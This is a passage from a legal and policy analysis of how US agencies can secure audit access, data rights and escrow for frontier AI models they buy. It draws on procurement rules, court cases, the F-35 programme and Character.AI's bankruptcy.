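Wider access would have taken a lot of time and work. Of the six drug companies that received GAO's demand, apparently only Hoffmann-La Roche complied voluntarily. According to Merck, GAO's auditors spent two years at Hoffmann-La Roche without finishing, until the company withdrew. In 1972, two years before the demand, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had told Congress that working out each drug's share of indirect costs would be "a waste of time". Because Merck refused, GAO waited more than eight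 years for a ruling, longer than most AI models stay on sale.

### What the wording would reach at an AI developer

A frontier model resembles Merck's drugs in the ways that mattered to the majority. The developer spends heavily on research before any agency signs, then sells the result to many customers at a list price. It can most easily tie the costs of running the model, such as computing and electricity, to the product sold. Training looks like research and development, so even the records of what it cost are probably closed to examination.

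GAO could reply that a final training run is a direct cost, because the majority defined indirect costs as those not directly attributable to a particular product, and the run produces one particular model. White read the opinion as letting GAO examine the costs of research devoted solely to the product the government bought. But winning this argument would only show GAO what the training run cost, and an agency worried about the model's behaviour needs to know what data the model was trained on.

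Even Blackmun's narrow list would let GAO check that the contractor delivered the product specified and verify the statements on which the contract was based. So the more precisely the contract describes the model, the more records become pertinent. An order that just says "access to Claude" leaves very little to verify. But if it names a dated version and the vendor won the order by citing certain safety tests, the results of those tests help show whether the vendor told the truth.

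The table applies this reasoning to a contract that contains the GAO paragraph of 52.215-2. Its entries are inferences from the Merck opinions, which concerned cost records rather than technical ones.

| Record | Probably open to GAO? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs behind the agency's bills | Yes | They show whether the vendor charged the right amount |
| Logs of which model version answered the agency's requests | Yes, if the contract names a version | They show whether the vendor delivered it |
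| Cost of running the service | Yes | Direct cost |
| Cost of the training run | Doubtful | Research and development, unless attributable to this product alone |
| Data sources, filtering steps and training settings | No | They concern the product, and predate the contract |
| Safety tests that the contract requires or the vendor cited to win it | Yes | They verify a term or a statement behind the contract |
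| Other internal safety tests | Probably not | Nothing in the contract depends on them |
| Incidents in the agency's own service | Probably | They concern performance of the contract |
| Incidents during training or at other customers | Probably not | They concern other business |

Even where the table has a "yes," the right to examine the vendor's records belongs to GAO, which works for Congress. The agency using the model can ask GAO for help but can't direct it.

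### Commercial purchases and the 2025–26 rewrite

Most contracts for frontier models probably don't contain clause 52.215-2. Agencies buy the models as commercial products or services, and in 1995 regulators wrote a shorter access term for those in clause 52.212-5. They explained in the Federal Register that year that 52.215-2 lets both GAO and the agency examine records, while the new term lets only GAO do so.

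According to the 2009 stimulus rule in the Federal Register, 52.215-2 provides authority to audit subcontracts, but 52.212-5 does not. The paragraph also left out the right to interview employees because, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2009), the statute did not specify that it applied to commercial items. If a model was bought through a reseller, GAO could therefore examine the reseller's invoices but nothing at the developer.

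The FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, has been rewriting the entire regulation since 2025. The regulation's rewritten *Part 52* (2025) lists 52.212-5 as "reserved", meaning empty. Older contracts still carry the clause, and a December notice in the Federal Register (2025) still invited comments on the clause's record-keeping burden.

GAO's right to examine records survived because a statute requires it. The *FAR Overhaul* text for Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial purchases, now puts this right in a paragraph of 52.212-4, the general terms for such contracts. The parties may adapt much of 52.212-4 to commercial practice, but not this paragraph. An agency head can waive it, but the waiver procedure is in the part on foreign purchases and seems unlikely to help an American developer.

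The new Part 12 also makes it harder to add a stronger right to examine records. It bans cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial purchases, which removes an agency's usual ground for auditing. Agencies generally may not make vendors of commercial software provide technical information that the vendors don't customarily give the public, though "generally" leaves room for an agency that can explain why it needs the information. A contracting officer who wants a clause from outside the approved list needs a formal deviation or a direction in the agency's FAR supplement. GSA used a deviation for its AI clause, so these rules don't prohibit a stronger right.

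The Pentagon adopted the new text from 1 February 2026. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* lets its officers treat goods and services from "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial even when they don't meet the usual definition. Nontraditional contractors are companies that have not recently done defence work under the government's full cost-accounting rules, and they may include some AI developers. A model adapted for the military could therefore come with the more limited audit terms that apply to commercial purchases.

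None of this is final. On 18 September 2026, the FAR Council proposed permanent versions of Part 12 and of Part 15, which governs negotiated contracts (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). Comments closed on 19 October, and the council has not said when it will issue final rules. It is also considering renumbering every clause (Wiley, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026), so anyone borrowing from 52.215-2 should copy its words into the contract rather than cite its number.

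### Other transaction agreements

The FAR does not govern other transaction agreements, so neither access clause applies by default. However, the statute behind the Pentagon's prototype agreements, 10 U.S.C. 4022, requires any agreement that provides for total payments of more than $5 million to let the Comptroller General examine the records of any party and of any entity that takes part in performing the agreement.

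The rule does not contain the words "directly pertinent". On its face it therefore opens more than 52.215-2, possibly including training records, and it covers a developer working behind another company. A developer's lawyers would presumably try to narrow the clause to records about the project. The exceptions, though, favour companies that are new to government work:

- The requirement does not apply to a company, or a unit of one, that made no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the previous year.
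- If a company's only government agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO may see only the types of record that those earlier agreements opened.
- The head of the contracting activity may waive the requirement in the public interest, after sending Congress and GAO the reasons before signing.
- GAO's access ends three years after the final payment.

GAO's access to records under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could depend on these details. Each agreement has a $200 million ceiling, far above the threshold. The Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, but the threshold most naturally refers to the ceiling. Google has sold cloud services to agencies for years and would struggle to claim the newcomer's exemption. OpenAI signed through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, which might be exempt if it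 had no earlier agreement with audit access. GAO would then have to seek the parent company's records on the ground that the parent participated in the work, and the parent might claim its own exemption.

Under the second exception, a developer that accepts only a narrow audit clause in one prototype deal can limit GAO to the same types of record in the next, provided it does no ordinary government contracting in between. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to ask for technical records in 2025, when four competing developers wanted its business.

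Inspectors general keep their subpoena power under these agreements too, because it comes from a statute. The Pentagon can also negotiate an access right for itself, and section 4022 does not limit that right to financial records.

### A company's reports on itself

An AI developer's most informative records may be its candid internal assessments, such as a review of why a model misbehaved in testing. In the 1980s, two appeals courts considered requests for comparable documents and reached different results because the requests came from different officials.

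In *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corp.* (3d Cir. 1986), the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which checks contractors' costs for the Pentagon, asked for the company's internal audit reports, and Westinghouse refused. The Pentagon's inspector general then subpoenaed them. Westinghouse argued that the inspector general was acting on behalf of the DCAA, which had no subpoena power. The court enforced the subpoena anyway, because the reports were relevant to the inspector general's own work on waste and fraud.

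By the time of *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Co.* (4th Cir. 1988), DCAA had its own subpoena power, which it used to demand the shipbuilder's internal audits. The court refused, holding that Congress had given DCAA access to factual records of the costs charged to the government, but not to internal auditors' subjective views of how the company was run. In a second Newport News case that year, the court let DCAA have the company's tax returns. Johnson and colleagues cite that ruling to support access to general corporate records.

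By analogy, a contract auditor with standard powers could probably get a developer's log of an incident in the agency's service, but not the safety team's memo about what went wrong. An inspector general could subpoena both. Companies have a fair argument for keeping such reviews private, since employees may write less frankly if they expect a customer to read them. Congress responded to this worry in the defence authorization act for 2013, which requires the Defense Contract Audit Agency to document why it needs an internal audit report and lets it use the report only to test the company's internal controls and business systems. An AI buyer could offer similar limits in exchange for access.

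### Naming the technical records

A clause that avoids these gaps would give the agency its own right, separate from GAO's, with the following elements.

- A list of records for each model version in service: data sources and filtering steps, training settings, safety-test results including unpublished ones, incident reports, and changes to the weights, system prompt and filters. The list should mention internal reviews expressly, because of Newport News.
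- A statement that access does not depend on how the contract is priced, or on whether the vendor made the record before signing. Without it, the vendor can repeat Merck's argument.
- An index of existing records before award, and a duty to keep them until three years after final payment. The vendor can't go back and document a finished training run, so the agency should learn about any holes while it can still choose another product. For incident logs, this duty should override the deletion of government data when the contract ends.
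- Regular performance reports on testing and incidents, with a right to examine the material behind them. This borrows from 52.215-2, and it gives auditors somewhere to start.
- Named examiners, including the contracting officer, the agency's inspector general and any outside assessor.
- Interviews with the staff who trained and tested the model, and a promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against former staff who answer the examiners' questions.
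- A flow-down that names the developer. If the agency buys through a reseller, it should get the developer's signature on the access terms before placing the order.
- A deadline in working days, and rules for reading sensitive files on the vendor's premises without taking copies. A limit on the length of each visit would answer the complaint about GAO's two years at Hoffmann-La Roche.

Few agencies could get all of this from a leading developer. It makes sense for an agency to start with incident reports and test results for the version in service, because the developer probably has them already and they reveal less to a competitor than the training data would. An agency is more likely to get full training records if its order is large and it asks before placing it.

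## Claiming rights in data and software, as defence buyers do

A buyer that obtains a vendor's technical material still needs permission to copy it, change it, or pass it to another company for repair or review. Data rights give the buyer that permission, and US defence contracts have the most detailed rules on them. Under those rules, the government gets very few rights in a privately funded frontier model, but it can get considerably more in anything it pays a vendor to add.

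### Licences that follow the money

DFARS, the defence supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, contains the rules for computer software and technical data (recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings and manuals). The version in force since 1 February 2026 is in the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* and has four standard licences.

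| Who paid for development | Licence | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | Unlimited rights | Anything, including publishing the material or letting others sell it |
| Government and vendor | Government purpose rights | Anything inside government; outside it, only government work, which includes giving the material to rival bidders |
| Vendor alone (technical data) | Limited rights | Use the data internally, but not for manufacture, and share it outside only in a few cases such as emergency repair |
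| Vendor alone (software) | Restricted rights | Run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it |

Government purpose rights become unlimited after a negotiable period, nominally five years from the signing of the contract. When the Pentagon wrote the rule in 1995, some companies said five years was too short. The Pentagon replied in the Federal Register that the parties could agree on a longer period.

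The government gets unlimited rights in some material regardless of who paid to develop it, including the instructions needed to operate and maintain a product. Even where it has only limited rights, the government may show the data to an outside adviser whose contract is mainly for impartial help in overseeing a programme, provided the adviser has no ties to the main contractor or its direct competitors. An independent AI evaluator could qualify as such an adviser.

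"Paid" has a technical meaning here. Development counts as privately funded unless the vendor charges the cost directly to a government contract, so research that a company books as general overhead is private even if its government contracts help cover that overhead. Overruns on a fixed-price contract don't count, so a vendor that spends $3 million on a $2 million contract can't use the extra million to argue that it shared the cost of development. Officials are supposed to apply the test to the smallest part of a product that is practical to separate, so one program may contain a routine with unlimited rights next to one with restricted rights.

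These rules build on a statute Congress passed in 1984, after scandals over the prices the military paid for spare parts. The Pentagon often couldn't invite rival bids because it lacked the drawings or the right to share them. According to a later rulemaking notice, reproduced in vLex's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements*, the statute also protects developers by entitling a private party to restrict the release of privately developed data outside the government. For decades software and technical data had separate rules. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Patents, Data, and Copyrights* (2010) proposed merging them, and the 2026 text does so. That text is still provisional. In its guide *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), the law firm Wiley says it expects a formal rulemaking to follow.

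### The exception for commercial software

For commercial software, by contrast, the Pentagon normally accepts the licence that the vendor offers the public, unless the licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the user's needs. Software counts as commercial if it has regular uses outside government and the vendor has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. It remains commercial if it needs only "minor modification" for the government. ChatGPT and the general version of Claude clearly qualify.

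Similar rules apply to hosted services. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* says officials should generally buy cloud services on commercial terms. They must still check those terms against the agency's needs, and the office requesting the service must supply its requirements for inspection, audit and investigation. An official who wants better access to an AI vendor can cite that duty when the vendor insists on its standard terms.

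The four standard licences would suit a frontier model poorly. Restricted rights allow the software to be used on only one computer at a time, while a large model often runs across many processors and serves thousands of people. The DFARS software rules also don't cover software ordered from GSA's schedule, so a military office that buys a model there relies on GSA's clause and the vendor's licence.

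### Claims, markings and delivery

When the DFARS rules do apply, each bidder must list before award the data and software that it will supply with restrictions, the licence it claims for each item, and the basis for the claim. A bidder that omits the list gets a chance to provide it, and can't win the contract if it still doesn't. The Pentagon attaches the winner's list to the contract, although the list does not by itself decide anyone's rights. A civilian agency could require the same list for any customised AI system, so that the vendor must state which parts it regards as its own while the agency can still choose another vendor.

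The contractor then has to mark each restricted item with prescribed wording. If it uses the wrong wording, it has 60 days to fix the mark after officials notify it. If it omits the mark, the government may generally release the material. The contractor has six months to ask permission to add the mark, and it must show that the omission was accidental and pay for the correction. An AI company used to private customers could easily get this wrong, for instance by sending training logs with only its usual confidentiality notice.

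Officials can challenge a restriction if they have reasonable grounds to doubt it, but wanting more rights is not enough. The contractor has to keep records that justify its markings, but for commercial products officials must presume private funding even if the vendor offers no justification. To win a challenge, they have to produce evidence that the funding wasn't private, and most of that evidence is in the vendor's accounts. The procedure is therefore nearly useless against a commercial base model, though it could work against a vendor that claims private ownership of a customisation the government plainly paid for.

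Claiming these rights does not oblige the vendor to hand anything over. A licence covers what the government may do with material it receives, so a separate part of the contract has to say what the vendor must deliver, in what form and by when. The government can hold unlimited rights in software it has never possessed. This matters more for hosted AI than for most defence equipment, because a subscription normally delivers only the model's answers.

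A deferred ordering clause can repair some omissions by letting the government order data or software "generated" under the contract until three years after it accepts the last item or the contract ends, whichever is later. "Generated" means first created in performing that contract. The clause would cover logs from a fine-tuning job that the agency commissioned, but not the records of the base model's training, which happened earlier. An agency should also require the vendor to keep the files, since it can't order deleted ones.

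The government usually pays less if it settles the price at the start. The rules require officials to have bidders price each item of data or software separately, where practicable. The contract can then give the government options to buy later at those prices, which the vendor set while it still had competitors. Officials may not make a bidder give up rights in privately funded software as a condition of winning. But they may consider the effect of the bidder's restrictions when they compare bids, so a vendor that refuses to sell those rights can lose to one that agrees.

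### The F-35's missing data

The F-35 fighter programme is the best-known case of a buyer waiting too long to claim these rights. When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the aircraft in 2001, it gave the company broad responsibility for supporting it and did not secure much of the technical data the military would need to maintain it independently. GAO found in 2014 that the programme had no long-term plan for intellectual property, and recommended that the Pentagon work out which data rights it already owned, which critical data it lacked, and what that data would cost.

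A 2023 GAO review found that, as of March, only about 55% of the fleet could fly at least one of its missions at a given time, far below the programme's goals. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair, and the military was behind schedule in setting up its own repair depots. Squadron mechanics lacked technical data and training. In 2024 GAO reported that the estimated lifetime cost of sustaining the US fleet had risen 44% in five years, from $1.1 trillion to $1.58 trillion.

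The missing data explains only part of this. The military also plans to fly the aircraft for longer than it once did, and spare parts were short. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* makes a similar point about army vehicles, citing a GAO study in which lack of parts accounted for 70% of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's readiness shortfalls. But missing data can contribute to parts shortages, because a buyer without technical data will find it harder to get parts from anyone except the original maker.

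Buying the data now would be slow. The Pentagon would have to identify each missing item and find out who owns it. The owner may be a subcontractor whose data Lockheed has no permission to disclose. Under the DFARS, officials generally negotiate for extra rights only if they need to show the data to outsiders, or if they expect competition to save more than the rights cost. For limited-rights data, they must first consider alternatives such as reverse engineering. The owner can also refuse to sell. According to Defense Daily, in June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee wanted a list of critical F-35 data rights and an estimate of the cost of buying them for repairs. GAO had recommended much the same exercise 12 years earlier.

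An AI model stays in service for a year or two rather than decades, so there is less reason to buy what is needed to maintain a particular model. The lesson about timing still holds, because an agency that has built its work around one vendor's model will pay more for that vendor's logs and tuning files than it would have paid before award.

### Right to repair in the defence bills

Cases like the F-35 led to a campaign in Congress for a military "right to repair". In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would have barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from signing a contract that did not require the company to supply the data needed to operate and sustain the equipment. Donnelly's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* describes the lobbying against this provision. The final law left it out and instead, in section 805, required the Pentagon to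 identify where it lacked data and negotiate with contractors to fill the gaps.

Supporters returned in 2026 with a broader proposal. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Goodlander, 2026) would give the Pentagon government purpose rights by default in all technical data and software delivered under its contracts and other agreements. A contractor seeking to keep tighter control would need "clear and convincing evidence" of its entitlement. It would have to itemise its claims, document its private funding and mark the deliverables correctly, and any failure to do so would trigger the default.

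The House committee adopted the amendment with bipartisan support, as Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reported. The full House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. According to POGO (2026), a watchdog group that backs the right to repair, a motion to bring the Senate's bill to the floor then failed by 50 to 46, though negotiators could still work from the Senate committee's text. That text has a similar default, but Defense Daily quotes wording that limits it to "noncommercial products". In early November, Congress still had to produce a final bill, according to Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026).

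Fifteen industry associations argued against both versions in September, in the *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions* (2026). They said a company that develops technology with its own money expects to recover it from commercial customers as well as the Pentagon. If the company fears losing control of the technology, it may refuse to sell to the military, or offer "a lesser or older version". The associations added that commercial companies don't have to keep the accounting records that would prove who funded what. They also argued that the bills cover manufacturing data, which the military would use to set up new production lines, and that repair manuals already come with unlimited rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) instead backed another section of the House bill, which would create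 a mediation body and an ombudsman for intellectual property disputes.

Supporters reply that contractors make much of their money after the sale. POGO's *Right to Repair Saves Money, Strengthens National Security* puts operation and maintenance at up to 70% of a programme's cost and cites a GAO finding that contractors sometimes bid low to profit from the upkeep. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* gives the army secretary's favourite example, a fin for a Black Hawk helicopter's fuel tank that the vendor sells for $14,000. An army team scanned the part and printed a prototype in 43 days, though a prototype must still pass safety tests before it can be used in flight.

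The investment argument seems weak for a weapon that only governments buy, because the maker has nowhere else to sell it and the Pentagon ends up paying for its development anyway. The argument is much stronger for AI developers, who sell mostly to private customers and could turn the Pentagon down. Getting an older version would also be a real loss, because AI models improve within months. The Senate's limit to noncommercial products is therefore sensible.

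The House approach applies to software that a contractor delivers, so it would not cover a model that stays on the developer's own computers. It might well cover a copy handed over to the Pentagon, like the static version of Claude that the district court described. The developer could probably prove that it paid for the base model, but a mistake in the paperwork would let the Pentagon give the weights to a competitor for government work. A developer might stop handing over copies to avoid that risk, and the Pentagon would then lose the arrangement that gives it the most control over changes to the model.

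### Applying the funding test to an AI system

The government gets only the ordinary commercial licence to **the base model**, because the developer paid for the model and sells it commercially. For a hosted service, that licence usually means permission to send requests and use the answers. Paying subscription fees doesn't make the government a funder of development. A normal order also doesn't require the developer to deliver records of the original training. The Pentagon has been planning guidance on its access to AI training data, according to the recommendations page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but it will still have to negotiate for that access.

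Money from an "other transaction" agreement could complicate this, because these agreements often pay for development and leave the parties to negotiate the rights. A careful developer will not spend government money on its general training runs.

Rights in **prompts and outputs** don't depend on the funding test. The Pentagon's cloud rules define "Government data" as anything the government creates or obtains in the course of official business, which covers the prompts staff write and the answers they receive. "Government-related data" is what a contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data, so it should include logs of prompts and answers. The rules leave the details of ownership and delivery to the contract. An agency should ask for the logs in an open format, with the model version and time recorded for each answer, because it may need them to investigate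 a bad decision.

**Test results** are the easiest to secure. Under the DFARS rules, the government gets unlimited rights in test data produced under a contract if the contract specified the test as part of the work. It could publish the results or give them to another agency. Tests the vendor ran on its own initiative don't qualify. The rule is in the clause for noncommercial work, which a plain subscription won't contain. The buyer therefore has to copy the rule into the order and add a duty to deliver the full results, including failures.

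**A fine-tuned version** made with public money is the hardest case, and much depends on how the vendor tuned it. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections called an adapter. Suppose the weights in one layer form a table W with *d* rows and *k* columns. The vendor trains two smaller tables, B with *d* rows and *r* columns and A with *r* rows and *k* columns, and the tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. If *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, the layer has about 67 million base weights, but the vendor trains 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

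An adapter is a separate file, so the funding test is fairly easy to apply. If the government paid for all of the tuning, it should get unlimited rights in the adapter and no additional rights in the base model. The test is harder to apply to full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The vendor would argue that subtracting the old weights from the new ones isolates exactly what the public paid for. The government could reply that the file works only as a whole and can't practicably be separated into parts, so the government has government purpose rights in all of it, including the results of the developer's original training. The vendor has the better argument, since anyone who holds both files can easily do the subtraction. But no developer will want to risk the whole base model on this point, and most would insist on a special licence before starting.

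A vendor could also claim that light tuning is a "minor modification", which would keep the whole product commercial and under the vendor's licence. The rules were written for programs and manuals, so whether weights count as software or technical data is debatable. A contract for fine-tuning should answer both questions explicitly, name the adapter or tuned weights as a deliverable, and override any clause, such as GSA's, that would require the vendor to delete them when the contract ends.

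Even then, the agency may own an adapter it can't run. An adapter is a set of corrections to a base model's weights, and only the developer and its hosts hold those weights. The adapter does not work on a different model, and it stops being useful when the vendor retires the base version. Ownership still lets the agency forbid the vendor to reuse the tuning for other customers, and it may let the agency move to another cloud company licensed to host the same base model.

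The training examples, settings and tests used to tune a model are often worth more to an agency than the adapter. With them, the agency can tune a competitor's model for the same job. It can also check what the vendor taught the model during tuning, though not during earlier training. These files cost little to deliver, and if the agency supplied the examples, it already has most of them. An agency that wants to keep running a tuned model without the vendor should either start from a model with public weights, which is usually less capable, or secure access to the base weights as well, for example through escrow.

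## Putting a model in escrow

A leading developer will rarely hand over its base weights when it signs a contract. It may be more willing to put a copy in escrow, as software vendors have done with source code since at least the early 1980s. Reported court cases show fairly well where that arrangement fails. Escrow is harder for frontier models because most agencies buy only a hosted service and because a model released from escrow needs expensive hardware to run.

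### How source-code escrow works

In the early computer industry, companies often gave software away to help sell machines. As machines became cheaper, software became the larger part of the bill and vendors started to guard it. *Software Escrow in Bankruptcy* (Conley and Bryan, 1985) describes how vendors shipped only object code, the version a computer executes, and kept back the source code because it would help a competitor imitate the program. Vendors also risked losing trade-secret protection if they let the source code circulate freely.

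Escrow was the compromise between this secrecy and the customers' need for maintenance. Vendor, customer and escrow agent sign a three-party agreement that tells the agent when to release the code. Banks and law firms did this work at first, and by 1985 computer consultancies were advertising themselves as professional agents who could also check the material. Conley and Bryan list four things a customer needs:

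- a deposit complete enough to give the customer, or someone it appoints, a thorough understanding of the software
- a new deposit whenever the software changes
- a technically competent person to check each deposit
- immediate handover if the vendor defaults for any reason, including bankruptcy.

Immediate handover is difficult because somebody has to decide whether the vendor has defaulted. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (Raymond, 2007) describes two release procedures. Under the more common one, the vendor has a set time to object to the customer's request, and if it objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the parties resolve the dispute. Under "demand release", the agent hands over the deposit as soon as the customer gives notice, and a vendor that disagrees has to go to court afterwards. Vendors dislike demand release because a customer could threaten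 to use it in any dispute over support. An agency could ask for demand release only where the triggering event is easy to check, such as ten days without service, and accept the slower procedure for everything else.

The customer also needs a licence that lets it use the deposit after release. For ordinary software, the licence usually only needs to let the customer and its contractors maintain the customer's copy. A model licence should also cover fine-tuning the weights and running them on rented computers, since few agencies own suitable hardware.

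### Levels of verification

An escrow agent who accepts a sealed disk from a vendor doesn't know what is on it. Escrow companies therefore sell increasingly thorough checks, and each has a rough equivalent for a model.

| Check | Source code | Model |
|---|---|---|
| File listing | The agent confirms that the listed files are present and readable | The same, and the size of the weights file fits the stated number of parameters |
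| Build | The agent compiles the source into a working program | The agent loads the weights and gets sensible answers |
| Comparison | The agent compares that program with the customer's copy | The agent sends the same prompts to the deposited model and the live service |
| Full rebuild | Outsiders install and run the whole system on clean machines, using only the deposit | Outsiders run the whole production system and put it through the agency's tests |

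Incomplete deposits are a real risk, since a vendor has no commercial reason to document its code for a stranger. Escrow companies have long advertised that most of the deposits they examine are incomplete, but they profit from that message. Customers may also pay for checks mainly on deposits they already doubt, so the figures are weak evidence about deposits in general. A buyer should pay for one full rebuild before relying on the service, and repeat it after major changes.

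Even a perfect model deposit gives an agency less than source code would, because weights are at least as hard to read as object code. The nearest thing to source code is the training data, together with the programs and settings the developer used. Few agencies could afford to repeat the training run to rebuild the model from those. An agency with escrowed weights can therefore keep a service going, and may be able to correct some faults by fine-tuning, but it can't repair the model the way a programmer repairs a program.

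### What happens in a bankruptcy

When an American company files for bankruptcy, a trustee, or the company's own management acting in that role, decides which of its contracts to keep. The trustee can "reject" an executory contract, one under which both sides still have duties. Software licences are often executory, because the vendor still owes maintenance and the customer still owes confidentiality.

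In 1985 a federal appeals court let Richmond Metal Finishers, which had filed for bankruptcy, reject a technology licence it had granted to Lubrizol. The court considered only whether the contract was executory and whether rejecting it would benefit the bankrupt company. Lubrizol lost the right to use the technology and was left with a claim for money against a bankrupt company. The judges conceded that their ruling could have a "general chilling effect" on deals with struggling companies, but thought that only Congress could change the law.

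Congress did so in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the customer can now keep its rights as they stood just before the filing, if it keeps paying royalties. It can't force the bankrupt company to supply maintenance or new versions. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so it probably covers model weights. The Supreme Court removed much of what was left of Lubrizol in 2019, when it held in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* that rejecting a contract breaches it but does not cancel rights already granted.

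Section 365(n) also preserves the customer's rights under "any agreement supplementary to" the licence. According to the Senate report that Raymond quotes, Congress chose these words with escrow in mind, because the escrow agent is also a party and the terms are therefore in a separate document. The customer keeps its escrow rights even if the trustee rejects the escrow agreement too. A careful drafter therefore names the licence in the escrow agreement and calls the agreement supplementary to it. According to the report, the parties must also have agreed on access before the filing, and the material must physically exist on that day. If the vendor is three versions behind with its deposits, the customer has a secure right only to the older model.

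**Hosted services** fit this scheme badly. A subscriber may hold no licence to the weights. It would then have no rights in them to keep if the trustee rejected the subscription, and the escrow agreement would have no licence to supplement. To avoid this, the developer can grant a licence to the weights at signing, and the agency can promise not to use it until the weights are released from escrow. The Senate report suggests that section 365(n) can also protect a licence that begins on a future event. Still, "the developer grants" is safer than "the developer will grant", which a trustee could describe as an unperformed promise. A reseller can't grant this licence unless the developer has authorised it to.

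**Release conditions** triggered by a bankruptcy filing may be unenforceable. Section 365(e) generally prevents a party from changing a contract solely because the other side is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy, and Raymond found no clear answer to whether this blocks such a release. An American Bar Association committee used this trigger in a model agreement it published in 1992, though other lawyers had warned against it. It is safer to tie release to the trustee's rejection of the licence, or to a failure of service unrelated to the vendor's finances.

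A customer also has to be careful about acting on its own, because a bankruptcy filing automatically stays, or freezes, attempts to take the bankrupt company's property. In a 1987 case, a buyer called Codex ended its contract with a bankrupt computer supplier without asking the court first, and had to pay punitive damages. While the trustee is still deciding, the customer can instead make a written request under Section 365(n)(4). The trustee must then perform the contract or provide the intellectual property it holds, as far as the contract allows, and must not interfere with the customer's right to get the material from the escrow agent.

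The trustee may instead sell the business. It can transfer the contract to a buyer who promises to perform it, and a clause that releases the deposit on such a transfer may be void. It can also sell assets "free and clear" of other people's interests. In 2003 an appeals court held in *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* that such a sale had ended a tenant's lease, even though the law protects tenants whose leases a trustee rejects. Lawyers worried that the buyer of a software company could end its licensees' rights in the same way. In the 2014 Crumbs Bake Shop case, a New Jersey bankruptcy court held that a sale did not end the rights of licensees who had not consented to losing them. Because the question is still open, an agency that hears of a sale should object promptly and ask the court to protect its licence.

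### Character.AI as a test

Character.AI, which runs a consumer chatbot service, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said its platform would stay up while it looked for a buyer and would close if it found none. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's court papers showed it was still using up large amounts of cash.

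On 5 November the company published a court notice of its plan to sell substantially all its assets free and clear of other interests (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Objections were due on 18 November. On 2 December the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, including the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

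Suppose a public agency had depended on this service and had a conventional escrow clause. If the clause released the model on a bankruptcy filing, the company could have contested it under section 365(e). A clause triggered by the end of service would not have released the model, because the service never stopped, and neither would one triggered by rejection of the contract if the new owner took the contract over. The agency would have ended up with a supplier it had never vetted, and would have had 13 days from the published notice to object to losing its licence.

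Disney had been in a stronger position from the start. It had signed a transition services agreement with the company on 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing, and its offer set the opening terms for the assets it wanted. An agency that can't do without a model might also have to bid for a licence, but government budgets rarely allow for purchases at a bankruptcy auction on a few weeks' notice.

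Escrow would have been more useful if no buyer had appeared and the platform had closed. A leading developer seems less likely to end that way, because its models would attract bidders. Frontier customers are more likely to lose access for other reasons. In June 2026 Washington switched off Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, as Constantin (2026) recalled in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. A release condition based on loss of service would cover such an event on paper, but a government that can forbid a developer to supply a model could probably also forbid an American escrow agent to release it. A foreign agency would therefore want the agent and the deposit in its own country.

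### North Carolina's voting machines

North Carolina tried to use escrow for inspection as well as continuity. In August 2005 its legislature ordered every voting-machine vendor with a state contract to place all software "relevant to functionality, setup, configuration, and operation" in escrow. The current version of the law, the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems*, requires the deposit to include source and executable code, build scripts, design documents and a list of the programmers. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the system in use and keep that statement true. A wilful violation is a felony, and the state can add a civil penalty of up to $100,000.

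Diebold, which made the voting machines that 20 counties used, asked how it could deposit software that belonged to other companies. The State Board of Elections told bidders to deposit everything "available" and explain what was missing. The word "available" was not in the statute, so Diebold feared prosecution and sued on 4 November. According to the transcript of the Wake County Superior Court's *Motions Hearing* (2005), Diebold's lawyer argued that the company's own code was already in escrow for the state, but that it did not have the source code for Microsoft Windows and couldn't name every programmer who had worked on it. When the lawyer warned that perhaps no vendor could comply, the judge replied, "that ain't my problem." The judge dismissed the case because the state had not yet accused Diebold of anything.

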